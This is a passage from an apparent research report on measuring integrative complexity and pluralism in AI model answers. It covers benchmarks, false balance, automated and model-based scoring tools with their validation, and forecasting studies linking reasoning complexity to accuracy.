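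The rule against one-sided coverage encourages differentiation, but the rule against personal opinions could discourage one common form of integration. The answer about delivery vans scores 5 partly because the writer decides that empty streets would be worse than lost sleep. If a model gave that answer, the grader might treat the decision as the model's own political opinion. The model could still integrate by describing the trade-off and leaving the decision to residents. Neither way of connecting the views would improve the model's bias score, because failing to connect them is not one of the five faults.

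### Covering views without connecting them

Researchers who want models to reflect disagreement usually call this goal pluralism. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means being able to answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a shopkeeper's. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60 percent of residents support the car ban, such a model supports it in about 60 percent of repeated samples.

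Neither steerable nor distributional pluralism requires any single answer to be complex. A model could reproduce the residents' opinions exactly by writing "Ban them, they stink" 60 times and "Leave our cars alone" 40 times, and every answer would score 1. A model steered to a shopkeeper's perspective could give a simple or complex answer, depending on how that shopkeeper thinks about the issue.

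Overton pluralism is easier to confuse with integrative complexity, because covering several views resembles differentiation. The following answer covers five:

> Residents want clean air, shopkeepers want customers, commuters want to drive, disabled people want access and taxpayers want low costs. These are all fair demands.

It scores 3, whereas the answer about delivery vans scores 5 even though it considers only residents and shops. Sorensen and colleagues say a single answer can be Overton-pluralistic if it "synthesizes" the full set of reasonable answers. Although that word suggests integration, their definition requires only that the answer include everything in the set, so a list can qualify.

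The most developed test of coverage is OvertonBench. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own view, then rated from 1 to 5 how well answers by eight models represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4, so for each question

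coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found.

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across the questions. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only supporters of stricter laws and people with a mixed position would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version of the score weights each view by how many people hold it. The same answer would score 0.66 on this version, because about 61 percent of participants supported stricter laws and about 5 percent held the mixed position.

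The mixed position shows how much this rule differs from integrative complexity. People who held it wanted some regulation but also supported the right to own guns. An answer that explained how a law could respect both might satisfy them and leave everyone else feeling unrepresented. Its coverage would then be 1/6, half that of an answer that made two groups feel represented merely by describing their views. OvertonBench doesn't measure how views relate, so integration could affect the score only by making people feel better represented.

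The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 for coverage. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight represented it would raise coverage to only 0.69. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that human judges tended to see models with higher coverage as less politically neutral (a correlation of −0.41). One explanation is that a single centrist answer looks neutral but leaves out minority views. However, the comparison included only seven models and 15 questions, and a correlation of that size among seven models could easily be due to chance.

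Other coverage measures use claims or labels instead of people's ratings. PluralEval, from *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), splits people's answers in online discussions into small, non-overlapping claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Splitting a text this way tends to discard the connections between its claims. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a grader that labels each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The list of five demands and the answer about good and poor buses would presumably both get "both", although they score 3 and 5 for complexity.

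*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can recognise different opinions in someone else's text, which is a different ability from presenting them in its own answers. It uses 762 arguments on 100 topics from the debate site Kialo. GPT-4o rewrote each argument in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. In one task, a model reads a paragraph that mixes several of these versions and counts the distinct opinions. In another, it matches a rewritten argument to its original. In a third, it decides whether most of the arguments in a paragraph are for or against a proposal.

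The best model counted correctly in 36.2 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent for people. GPT-4o-mini had a smaller average error than people, however, at 0.94 compared with 1.01. On the 47 paragraphs that all twelve models got wrong, 71.5 percent of the predictions were too high. The models often mistook a new wording for a new opinion, which would inflate differentiation scores if a model made the same error when rating complexity. The twelve models are fairly old, so current ones may do better.

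Even a perfect count would not measure differentiation, because PERSPECTRA separates opinions more finely than integrative complexity scoring does. It counts "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" as two opinions, whereas a scorer of integrative complexity might treat them as two reasons for one opinion. None of the three tasks involves integration either. In the for-or-against task, the correct label is whichever side has more arguments in the paragraph, regardless of how the arguments relate to each other.

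All the models failed on 34 of the paragraphs in that task, and 20 of these contained a clear concession followed by a rebuttal, such as an admission that legal cannabis has health risks before an argument for legalising it. The models seem to have mistaken the concession for the conclusion. Writers of integrated passages often concede a point before reaching a verdict, so a reader who makes this mistake would misunderstand many of the highest-scoring answers.

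### False balance on settled questions

Reasonable people can disagree about banning cars. Whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact, and the evidence shows that they do not. Here are three possible answers, with unofficial scores of 1, 3 and 5:

> No. Vaccines do not cause autism, and parents have no good reason to refuse them on that account.

> Doctors regard vaccines as safe, while some parents believe that a vaccine caused their child's autism. Both views deserve respect.

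> Vaccines may be harmless to most children but trigger autism in a susceptible few. That would explain why doctors find no effect in large studies while some parents see one at home.

The correct answer scores lowest, and the highest-scoring answer is probably the most misleading, because it invents a way to reconcile the evidence with the error.

A critic could therefore object that integrative complexity rewards false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as if they were on equal terms. A defender could reply that the score describes the structure of a text and was never a measure of merit. The defender could add that a correct answer to the same question can be complex:

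> No. The signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children receive several vaccines. Parents can therefore be right that the signs appeared after an injection, while researchers are right that the injection did not cause them.

This could score 5 because it accepts the parents' observation and explains how it fits the researchers' conclusion. A stricter scorer might decide that it only rejects one explanation in favour of another, which does not count as differentiation.

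The defender is right when the score is only used to describe answers, but the reply doesn't help a developer who uses it to choose between models or to train one. The easiest way to raise an answer from 1 to 3 is to add a second view and call it legitimate, whether or not it is. A developer who rewarded complexity would therefore have to check accuracy separately.

Sorensen and colleagues warn that coverage can also produce false balance if developers define the Overton window badly. They count an answer as correct if people can conclusively verify it or the overwhelming majority would accept it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. The two categories can conflict. If enough people believed that vaccines cause autism, that claim would count as reasonable even though the evidence shows that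 they don't.

Sorensen and colleagues' approach can avoid this result because they introduce the window for questions without an established correct answer and allow developers to restrict it further. A benchmark that took its viewpoints straight from an opinion poll could not avoid it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state whose judgments define success, and for vaccines the choice between epidemiologists and the general public could decide whether "yes" belongs in the window. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that models in 2024 were bad at this.

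Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty by choosing questions about values, which factual recall can't resolve. Researchers who score complexity could do the same, but many questions about values also involve settled facts. Whether a city should ban cars, for example, depends partly on the settled fact that exhaust harms people. An answer that presented this harm as one respectable opinion among several might score a point or two higher for differentiation, but it would misinform the reader.

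## How software scores complexity, and where it goes wrong

A trained scorer can tell a second viewpoint from a hedge or a longer list of reasons. But scoring by hand is slow, and a study that compares two versions of a model may need scores for thousands of answers, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Older programs look for words and grammatical patterns that tend to accompany complex thought, while newer methods use language models to read the text or to help design the measurements. Any of these methods can give a high score to an answer that has the usual signs of complexity but considers only one viewpoint.

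### How AutoIC turns words into a score

AutoIC is a rule-based program that estimates integrative complexity from weighted words and phrases. It dates from 2014, and researchers still use it. For example, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* applies it to forecasters' written reasons.

*Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* (Conway, Conway and Houck, 2020) describes how developers built the scoring program. Expert scorers collected words and phrases that might indicate complex or simple thinking, then extended the list using synonym trees. The developers adjusted the program on one set of human-scored texts and tested it on new ones. The dictionary has over 3,500 root words and phrases, and many roots cover several forms, so "complex" also matches "complexity" and "complexly".

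The program scores a document in these steps:

1. It divides the document into paragraphs of equal size.
2. It gives each paragraph a base score of 1.
3. It adds points for the listed words and phrases it finds. These belong to 13 categories, which carry different numbers of points depending on how likely their words are to accompany complexity.
4. It stops at 3 if it has found only differentiation words, however many there are.
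5. It goes above 3 only if it also finds integration words or phrases, such as "proportional to" or "integrated with".
6. It averages the paragraph scores.

The ceiling at 3 copies the manual's rule for distinctions without a connection. AutoIC applies the rule to words, however, and a writer can use the words without making a distinction:

> Cars make people ill. Bicycles, on the other hand, harm nobody. There is no case for letting cars into the centre.

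A human scorer would probably give this a 1, because the contrast between cars and bicycles supports a single judgment and the last sentence rejects every other view. AutoIC starts at 1 and adds 2 points for "on the other hand", for a score of 3. Without that phrase, the score would be 1 if none of the other words is in the dictionary.

AutoIC can also miss complexity that a writer expresses in plain words. The previous section's answer about a minibus scores 5, but AutoIC can't score it above 3 unless some of the answer's everyday words are on an integration list.

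The developers never expected the program to score every passage correctly. They gave "on the other hand" 2 points because people rarely use the phrase without differentiating, so the program's accuracy depends on how often such assumptions hold.

### How well the scores agree with people's

In the original studies, AutoIC's scores had an average correlation of .46 with human scores for single paragraphs and .82 for whole documents. They can therefore account for about 21 percent of the variation in human scores for paragraphs and 67 percent for documents (the squares of the correlations). On texts the developers had not used to adjust the program, the paragraph correlation was .41. Later studies of religious writing, fictional characters, decision-making and smoking found paragraph correlations between .46 and .53.

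The best-known alternative, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), does much worse. It is a general program that counts words in psychological and grammatical categories. Conway and colleagues report that some researchers have used its analytic thinking score as a direct measure of integrative complexity, although the two correlate at only .14. LIWC's score therefore accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in expert scores.

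Averaging probably explains most of the gap between paragraphs and documents. If AutoIC scores one paragraph too high because of a stray phrase and another too low because the writer used plain words, the two errors partly cancel in the average. Suppose that the paragraphs in a document share the same underlying complexity and that human and AutoIC scores differ from it by independent random errors. A paragraph correlation of r then becomes, for averages of k paragraphs,

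k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = .46 and five paragraphs, the formula gives .81, almost the same as the .82 in the original studies.

Averaging does not remove every error. Conway and colleagues also compared AutoIC with human scores for 1,100 paragraphs from smoking counselling sessions, five from each session. The correlation for single paragraphs was .47, so the formula predicts .82 for whole sessions, but the actual figure was .70. One possible reason is that some errors recur. A counsellor who says "on the other hand" out of habit may get undeserved points in every paragraph, and averaging more paragraphs would not remove them. A language model can repeat a verbal habit across thousands of answers, so the average of even a very large sample could be precise but wrong.

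AutoIC probably matches human scorers less closely than it appears to, because its reliability has been compared with theirs using a different statistic. The University of Montana team that developed the program reported an alpha of .72 on the standard scoring test. *Finding uncommon ground*, a study of an extremist online forum, describes this as "just below .85 of human scorers". But the .72 seems to be Cronbach's alpha. If two scorers have a correlation of r, their alpha is roughly 2r / (1 + r), which is higher than r. The team's averages across nine datasets, an r of .46 and an alpha of .62, fit this formula closely. An alpha of .72 would then mean a correlation of about .56, whereas human scorers can qualify with a correlation of .85.

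Conway and colleagues also checked whether AutoIC detects differences that ought to exist. Fourteen classic works of philosophy averaged 2.60, US presidents' State of the Union speeches 2.10, and more than 37,000 essays by members of the public about their beliefs 1.96. Passing this test is fairly weak evidence that AutoIC measures integrative complexity, because average word length might also separate Kant from a short personal essay.

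Repeating published studies is a harder test, and AutoIC's results were mixed. Human scorers had found that counselling sessions were 0.74 standard deviations less complex when the smoker went on to quit. AutoIC's scores showed a difference of 0.77 on the same paragraphs and 0.39 on the full sessions. Human scorers had also found that the complexity of presidents' speeches fell by 0.33 standard deviations during their first term. AutoIC's scores fell by only 0.06, and they did not reproduce the original finding that the pattern depended on whether the president won re-election. AutoIC could therefore easily miss a modest effect of preference training on complexity.

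### When a person and a program disagree

In a 2014 response to AutoIC, Tetlock, Suedfeld, Metz and Scott called it a major effort but raised two problems that better correlations alone would not solve.

When a human scorer and an algorithm disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. Researchers normally treat the human score as correct, but people make mistakes too, and AutoIC can score far more text. In the failed replication on re-election, for example, human scorers had read 679 paragraphs of the speeches, while AutoIC scored all 18,495. Conway and colleagues suggest that the human scorers may have noticed something AutoIC missed, or that the original finding might have disappeared if the scorers had read the other 96.3 percent, but their data don't show which explanation is right.

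The other problem is that a new algorithm may not be able to reduce overestimates and underestimates at the same time. If AutoIC's developers cut the points for "on the other hand" from 2 to 1, the answer about bicycles would get a more accurate score, but many answers that use the phrase to introduce a real second viewpoint would score too low. To reduce both kinds of error, the program would need to use more of the surrounding text. Tetlock and colleagues also asked for clearer guidelines on how scorers should consider context, which would help human scorers as well as programmers.

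In *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with “Glass-box” Machine Learning*, Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues used social media comments scored for integrative complexity to test which of three assumptions behind dictionary programs causes the most error: that a text can be treated as an unordered collection of words, that a dictionary made for one domain works in another, or that the points for separate words add up. They found the most room for improvement in the third assumption. For example, a second "however" may be much weaker evidence of complexity than the first, and "but" may mean something different when "there is no excuse" follows it.

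AutoIC's developers have replied mainly with more evidence and a defence of dictionaries written by experts. They first tried letting an algorithm find the words that went with high scores, but what worked on one set of texts often failed on another. A person can foresee such failures. If one author always used "apart from" to introduce a new viewpoint, an algorithm trained on that author would give the phrase a high weight, whereas a person would realise that "I do not wish to be apart from you" isn't complex. AutoIC's paragraph-level correlations are fairly steady across different kinds of text, which supports this defence.

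The reply is less convincing on whether the software or the human scorers are right when they disagree, since most of the new evidence still uses human scores as the standard. The argument from experience is also limited, because the experts who set AutoIC's weights knew how people use "on the other hand" but couldn't have known in 2014 how an AI assistant would use it.

### Adding grammar to the word list

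*The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* describes a 2019 attempt to improve on AutoIC by adding syntax. The best classifier, V+POStags, combined 312 vocabulary features with the proportions of 45 parts of speech, such as adjectives and plural nouns. The researchers trained it on 639 human-scored texts and compared it with AutoIC on the 30 passages of the official scoring test.

| Result on the official test | V+POStags | AutoIC |
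|---|---|---|
| Passages given exactly the right level | 16 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| F1 (higher is better) | .49 | .40 |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| Correct among the five passages at levels 5 to 7 | 0 | 0 |

F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it assigns a level with how many of the passages at that level it finds. It does not distinguish near misses from large ones. Squared error penalizes larger misses more heavily, since a miss by one level adds 1 and a miss by three levels adds 9. V+POStags was exactly right more often, but AutoIC's mistakes were smaller on average. V+POStags never predicted a level above 4, so it necessarily missed the highest-level passages by a wide margin.

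The improvement in F1 amounts to three passages, and the paper's text gives a lower figure for V+POStags, .462. Robertson and colleagues also rounded AutoIC's fractional scores down, so that 2.9 counted as 2, which may have reduced its exact matches. The shared failure above level 4 is more informative. The training texts included only 20 passages at level 5 and two at level 7, very few for a classifier to learn from.

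V+POStags also relied on weak clues. In one passage that it correctly scored as 2, the presence of the word "too" contributed most to the score. A classifier can learn such an association from a few hundred texts even if it doesn't hold in the next few hundred.

Conway and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing 51 long extracts from the philosophical works with Donald Trump's words in each of his three 2016 debates with Hillary Clinton. AutoIC gave the philosopher the higher score in all 153 comparisons, and V+POStags did so in only 51. The V+POStags result looks worse than it is, because V+POStags gave every philosophical extract a 3 and the test counted ties as failures. It must have scored one debate below 3 and the other two at 3 or above.

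The test also put V+POStags at a disadvantage because each text was about 7,400 words long. Its vocabulary features record only whether a word appears, and in a text that long many of the listed words will appear at least once. AutoIC avoided this problem by dividing the text into paragraphs. AutoIC's developers also already knew roughly how it scored both Trump and the philosophers. The result is still a useful warning that a classifier that does well on short passages can be almost useless on long ones.

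### Newer methods and model raters

Madl and Cook-Greuter report the best agreement with human scores so far. They used a language model to write small programs that measure features of a text, such as the depth of its sentence structure and its use of connecting words. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered these programs and kept the ones that best predicted people's stage of ego development, a different psychological construct. The researchers then used linear regression to predict human integrative complexity scores from the surviving features.

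Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which, unlike an ordinary correlation, also falls if one scorer consistently gives higher scores than the other. The ICC was .77 on 155 expert-scored passages from UBC's training materials and .73 on 2,344 online comments. The second figure is more impressive because the comments were ordinary writing and the sample was large enough to give a narrow 95 percent confidence interval of .71 to .75.

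These figures apply to texts from the same two collections that the researchers used for calibration. They fitted the regression on nine tenths of the texts, tested it on the remaining tenth, and rotated until they had tested every text. This prevents the regression from memorising scores, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on a new kind of text. Text length may also explain part of the measure's correlation with ego-development stage, which fell from .88 to .56 when the researchers controlled for the number of words.

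The final score for these passages comes from a formula applied to measured features, not from a language model judging the viewpoints, so it could still confuse elaborate language with complex thought. A model rater, a language model instructed or trained to score texts, could in principle check whether the second viewpoint is really there, as a human scorer does. However, no published test seems to compare a current model's integrative complexity scores, assigned using the manual, with those of qualified human scorers. The nearest evidence concerns other constructs.

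The most discouraging result comes from the same paper, in which Madl and Cook-Greuter gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, the manual for scoring ego development, which experts judge from how people complete a set of sentences. The models chose the same stage as the expert 40.1 and 44.9 percent of the time, while trained scorers typically agree about 85 percent of the time. Some of the models' scores were three or four stages off.

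The test put the models at a disadvantage. The prompt required them to output the stage "and nothing else", so GPT-4o could not work through the evidence in writing. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The paper describes the test material inconsistently, as people's raw responses in one place and as examples from the manual in another. It also cites another team that refined its prompts, took the median of repeated runs and reached a weighted kappa of .78 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) on 58 single sentences. A bare prompt with a manual attached is therefore not good enough, but the 40 to 45 percent result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a better method.

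Madl and Cook-Greuter addressed this problem for ego development by replacing the single verdict with 75 narrower ratings, which a simple classifier then combined. This raised agreement with the expert to 86.1 percent. Something similar might work for integrative complexity. A researcher could ask a model to quote each viewpoint that the writer treats as legitimate, then quote the sentence that connects them, and only then choose a level. The answer about bicycles has no second viewpoint for the model to quote.

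Models have done better on constructs closer to differentiation and integration. *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024) used GPT-4 and other models to classify 347 adults' accounts of a conflict at work for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for a compromise. The models agreed with expert coders more than 80 percent of the time, although the best ones were somewhat weaker on humility. Deciding whether someone looked for a compromise is probably easier than deciding whether a passage implies a connection or states it, which is the difference between a score of 4 and a score of 5.

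Numerical scales also cause problems. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9 for qualities such as the negativity of campaign advertisements. The scores clustered around a few numbers, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Agreement between models was moderate at best, even within the same family. If a model rating complexity favoured 3 and 5 in this way, its scores would hide any shift to 4.

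Licht and colleagues found three ways to get better measurements:

- Use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score. If it gives 3 a probability of 50 percent, 4 a probability of 30 percent and 5 a probability of 20 percent, the usual output is 3 but the weighted average is 3.7.
- Ask which of two texts shows more of the quality, and repeat this for many pairs. A formula like the one for reward models in the first section then places all the texts on a scale.
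- Train a smaller model on human comparisons. About 1,000 pairs were enough to match or exceed much larger models that had only received instructions.

These methods need some adaptation for integrative complexity. A weighted average assumes equal steps between levels, so it may be safer to report a probability from the model, such as a 50 percent chance that the score is at least 4. Comparisons rank texts but do not show which have reached level 5, unless the researcher includes some passages whose levels are already known.

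Relying on consensus among several models does not solve the problem. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026), models from five companies rated the complexity of 44 decision scenarios and agreed almost perfectly, with an ICC of .997. The paper notes that this shows the ratings are consistent, not that they are correct by a human standard. Models would also agree closely if they shared a bias, such as giving extra credit for the phrase "on the other hand".

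### When the text is a model's answer

AutoIC bases a phrase's weight on how often people who use it are differentiating. If preference training taught a model to use the same phrase as a polite transition, it would be weaker evidence of differentiation, but AutoIC would still add 2 points for it.

An invented example shows how large this error could be. Suppose a model uses "on the other hand" in 5 percent of its one-paragraph answers before preference training and in 40 percent after it, the extra uses add no new viewpoints, and no other listed words appear. AutoIC's average score would rise from 1.1 to 1.8. That 0.7 increase is larger than the 0.64 gap between AutoIC's scores for classic philosophy and for the public's essays, yet none of it would reflect a change in complexity.

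The shortage of high-scoring examples also matters more for AI answers. If an assistant routinely presents two sides, many of its answers may score 3 or more, and the hard part is judging whether they connect the two sides. AutoIC and V+POStags performed worst above level 4. A tool could correlate well overall because it separates 1s from 3s, but still fail to distinguish a list of arguments from a trade-off.

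AutoIC cuts text into equal pieces, so it should be less sensitive than a human scorer to a model's habit of breaking its reasoning into bullets. But in a long answer, a cut can separate a connection from the views it connects. According to Robertson and colleagues, AutoIC counts integration words only if differentiation words have already brought the score to 3, so a concluding paragraph that resolves a conflict described earlier might get little credit.

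Model raters may also give higher scores to answers that are longer, more polished, or similar to their own writing. Preference training can change an answer's length and style as well as its reasoning, so any of these biases could be mistaken for an effect of training on complexity. The problem would be worst if a developer used one version of a model to judge another.

Human scores are not a perfect standard for such texts either. In *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), expert researchers who labelled conversations between teachers and an AI assistant agreed only moderately, particularly on the assistant's responses, which were longer and more intricate. Agreement between people and Claude 3.5 Haiku was also moderate at first, but it rose sharply when the researchers checked the model's labels instead of choosing their own. The model's labels may have captured things that people miss when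 labelling from scratch, but people may also accept a plausible label once they have seen it. A validation study should therefore have people score the texts before they see the model's scores.

### A minimum validation procedure

Before using any tool to compare a model's answers from before and after preference training, a researcher should at least do the following.

1. Collect new answers from both versions to the same questions, and fix the unit of scoring in advance. UBC's practice passages are not enough, because they are human writing and their official scores are public, so a model rater may have seen them in training.

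2. Have two qualified people score a sample without knowing which version wrote each answer or what the tool gave it. About 200 answers would be a reasonable start. If the tool's correlation with the human scores were .80, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about .74 to .84, compared with .62 to .90 for a sample of 30.

3. Include enough high-scoring answers to test the upper levels, if necessary by adding answers that the tool has scored highly. Answers on which several model raters disagree are also worth adding. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between human experts fell from 93 to 60 percent on texts where models disagreed strongly. The sample also needs answers on which the raters agree, since they may share a bias. Averages should come from the randomly chosen answers only, because the added ones would distort them.

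4. Send disagreements between the human scorers and the tool to another expert, who sees both scores but not their sources. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) uses a blind comparison of this kind for the coding of educational texts. It gives a partial answer to Tetlock and colleagues' question about who is wrong.

5. Report the results for each level, including how often the tool confuses a 3 with a 5. If the human scorers can't agree about that difference themselves, no tool can be validated on it.

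6. Lengthen and polish some simple answers without adding a viewpoint, and check that their scores stay the same. Experiments that remove markers such as "on the other hand" test the same weakness from the other direction. A model rater should come from a different developer than the models it scores, and its version and prompt should stay fixed throughout.

7. Compare the tool's errors before and after training. Suppose that the tool reports a rise of 1 point, but that it scored the earlier answers 0.2 too high and the later ones 0.7 too high. Half of the rise is then an error of measurement, and the best estimate of the real change is 0.5. The same correction works for the share of answers that reach a given level.

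The last check matters more than a high overall correlation. A tool that scores every answer half a point too high can still measure a change correctly. But if a tool's errors grow with the use of phrases that training makes more common, it can show a change that didn't happen, even with a correlation of .80.

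## Whether more complex reasoning is more accurate

Even a perfect measure of complexity would not show whether complex answers are more likely to be right. Most of the useful evidence on that question comes from forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, while a verdict on the car ban has no agreed answer to check it against. People who explain their forecasts in more complex ways tend to predict somewhat better, but the relationship is weak, and there is little evidence that the complexity itself makes the forecasts better.

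### Foxes and hedgehogs

The best-known study, Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), compared 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts with what later happened in international affairs. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports that conservatives did no better or worse than liberals, and optimists no better or worse than pessimists. Only the way the experts thought was consistently related to their accuracy. Borrowing two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who piece together many smaller, sometimes conflicting ideas "foxes".

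Tetlock used a questionnaire to place experts between these two extremes. Experts agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, some of which counted for more than others. *Quiz: Fox or Hedgehog?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that the weights came from factor analysis, a method for finding answers that tend to go together.

According to Collins, foxes predicted better on two measures in *Expert Political Judgment*. They were better calibrated, meaning events they called 70 percent likely happened closer to 70 percent of the time. They were also better at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* calls the advantage significant, but a statistically significant difference can still be small. Later studies of written explanations show more clearly how large the relationship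 is.

The questionnaire also recorded how experts described their own thinking rather than the structure of what they wrote. Experts who claim to welcome conflicting ideas may not use them, and those who do use them can still write a simple paragraph. The effect of thinking style is also hard to separate from that of other advantages. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) studied a later tournament with 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, and found that open-mindedness, cognitive ability and political knowledge all predicted accuracy.

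### The complexity of forecasters' explanations

In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) scored the first rationale (written explanation) that each forecaster gave for each question. They used AutoIC, the program that counts weighted words and phrases, and compared each forecaster's average score with their accuracy.

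One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. A forecaster who cited recent launches and saw "no slow down in sight" scored 1.5. Another argued that North Korea might want to regain attention, but that too much could cause trouble with China, and concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely.

In the preprint *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, the accuracy of 485 online workers who forecast events in 2019 had a correlation of .17 with overall complexity, .20 with its dialectical form and .11 with its elaborative form. The strongest of these correlations accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in accuracy.

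Length could explain part of this, since longer rationales had much higher AutoIC scores and length correlated with accuracy at .12. Dialectical and overall complexity predicted accuracy significantly better than length did, but elaborative complexity did not.

A second dataset, from a tournament that ended in 2015, had 1,948 entries, each covering one forecaster in one year. In it, dialectical and overall complexity each had a correlation of .28 with accuracy. Using comparison classes, which means checking how often similar events have happened before, had a slightly higher correlation of .32.

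Karvetski and colleagues had expected dialectical complexity to be more useful than elaborative complexity. Earlier research had linked dialectical complexity to lower confidence and less extreme opinions, and elaborative complexity to higher confidence and more extreme opinions. Overconfidence is more common than underconfidence in geopolitical forecasting, so reasoning that lowers confidence should usually help.

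AutoIC's errors probably lower the measured correlations, but not by much. If AutoIC's averages correlate at .82 with human scores, as they did for whole documents, and its errors are unrelated to forecasting skill, then using perfect human scores would raise the correlation of .20 to about .24 and the correlation of .28 to about .34.

A more serious problem in the second dataset is that some forecasters worked in teams. Forecasters in teams were more accurate and wrote more dialectical rationales. They could have forecast better because they shared information, and written "however" more often because they were answering each other. The difference in complexity was also tiny. After adjusting for length, Karvetski and colleagues estimated that working in a team added 0.08 points to a rationale's dialectical score, and that being a "superforecaster", one of the top performers from earlier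 years, added another 0.09.

### Sixty patterns in 55,463 forecasts

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, published in June 2026, studied the same tournament using a language model instead of word counts. Its researchers defined 60 patterns of reasoning, including the use of statistics, confirmation bias, extreme confidence, and dialectical and elaborative reasoning. GPT-4o read 55,463 forecasts with their rationales and scored each pattern 0 if it was absent, 1 if the evidence was partial or mixed, and 2 if it was clearly present.

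The researchers measured the error of a forecast with the Brier score:

error = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30 percent for an event that did not happen has an error of 0.3², or 0.09. To account for question difficulty, the researchers subtracted this error from the error of the "local crowd", usually the median of the previous 11 forecasts. A positive result meant the forecaster was more accurate than the crowd. They also averaged each forecaster's accuracy over a season, after adjusting for how well others did on the same questions.

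The researchers combined the patterns into one composite score using LASSO, a regression method that gives no weight to patterns that add little to the others. They fitted it to four fifths of the data at a time and tested it on the rest. They built a second composite in the same way from word count and 122 older text measures, including AutoIC's three scores.

| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
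|---|---|---|
| Composite of model-scored patterns | .19 | .51 |
| Composite of older text measures | .06 | .39 |

The model-scored patterns were clearly better at both levels. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring instead of GPT-4o, the correlations were .15 and .54, so the result did not depend on one model.

GPT-4o might have remembered how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out, so the researchers applied the same composite, without refitting it, to 42,809 rationales from another study. That study's questions were not resolved until the summer of 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to .16 and .46.

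However, the composite reflects people's numerical forecasts as well as their writing. GPT-4o saw each forecast, and the pattern with the largest positive weight was whether the forecast matched the rationale. Someone who writes that an event is very unlikely and then gives it a 60 percent chance has made a mistake that readers could not detect from the rationale alone.

### How much the complexity measures added

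Dialectical and elaborative reasoning, the two patterns closest to integrative complexity, contributed almost nothing to the composite. GPT-4o identified reasoning as dialectical if it included factors that point to conflicting conclusions, and as elaborative if it included factors that support the same conclusion. The paper calls these preliminary indicators, not a substitute for the seven-point scale. Neither requires the writer to explain how the factors affect each other, so they are closer to differentiation than to integration.

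The table below gives their weights in the regressions, with some stronger measures for comparison. A weight is the change in predicted accuracy when a measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The older measures were in separate regressions.

| Measure | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical reasoning, scored by GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
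| Elaborative reasoning, scored by GPT-4o | −0.001 | 0 |
| Oversimplification, scored by GPT-4o | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Match between forecast and rationale, scored by GPT-4o | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| AutoIC, dialectical | 0 | 0.004 |
| AutoIC, elaborative | 0 | 0 |
| AutoIC, overall | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison classes, older classifier | 0.005 | 0.048 |

A measure can correlate with accuracy and still get a weight of zero. If people who reason dialectically also tend to avoid oversimplifying, LASSO can keep one pattern and drop the other. But AutoIC's own correlations with accuracy cannot have been large, because none of the older text measures had a correlation above .03 with the accuracy of single forecasts, or above .28 with the accuracy of forecasters.

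The weight on oversimplification suggests that failing to see a problem's complexity matters more than writing in a complex way. This interpretation assumes that GPT-4o recognised oversimplification correctly, which is doubtful. When the researchers asked it about that pattern alone in a sample of 500 rationales, it found clear evidence in 341 and some evidence in another 153. It was far more selective when it scored all 60 patterns together. The label may therefore describe how a rationale compares on several related faults, not a fault that GPT-4o can identify in isolation.

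### Why averages predict better than single forecasts

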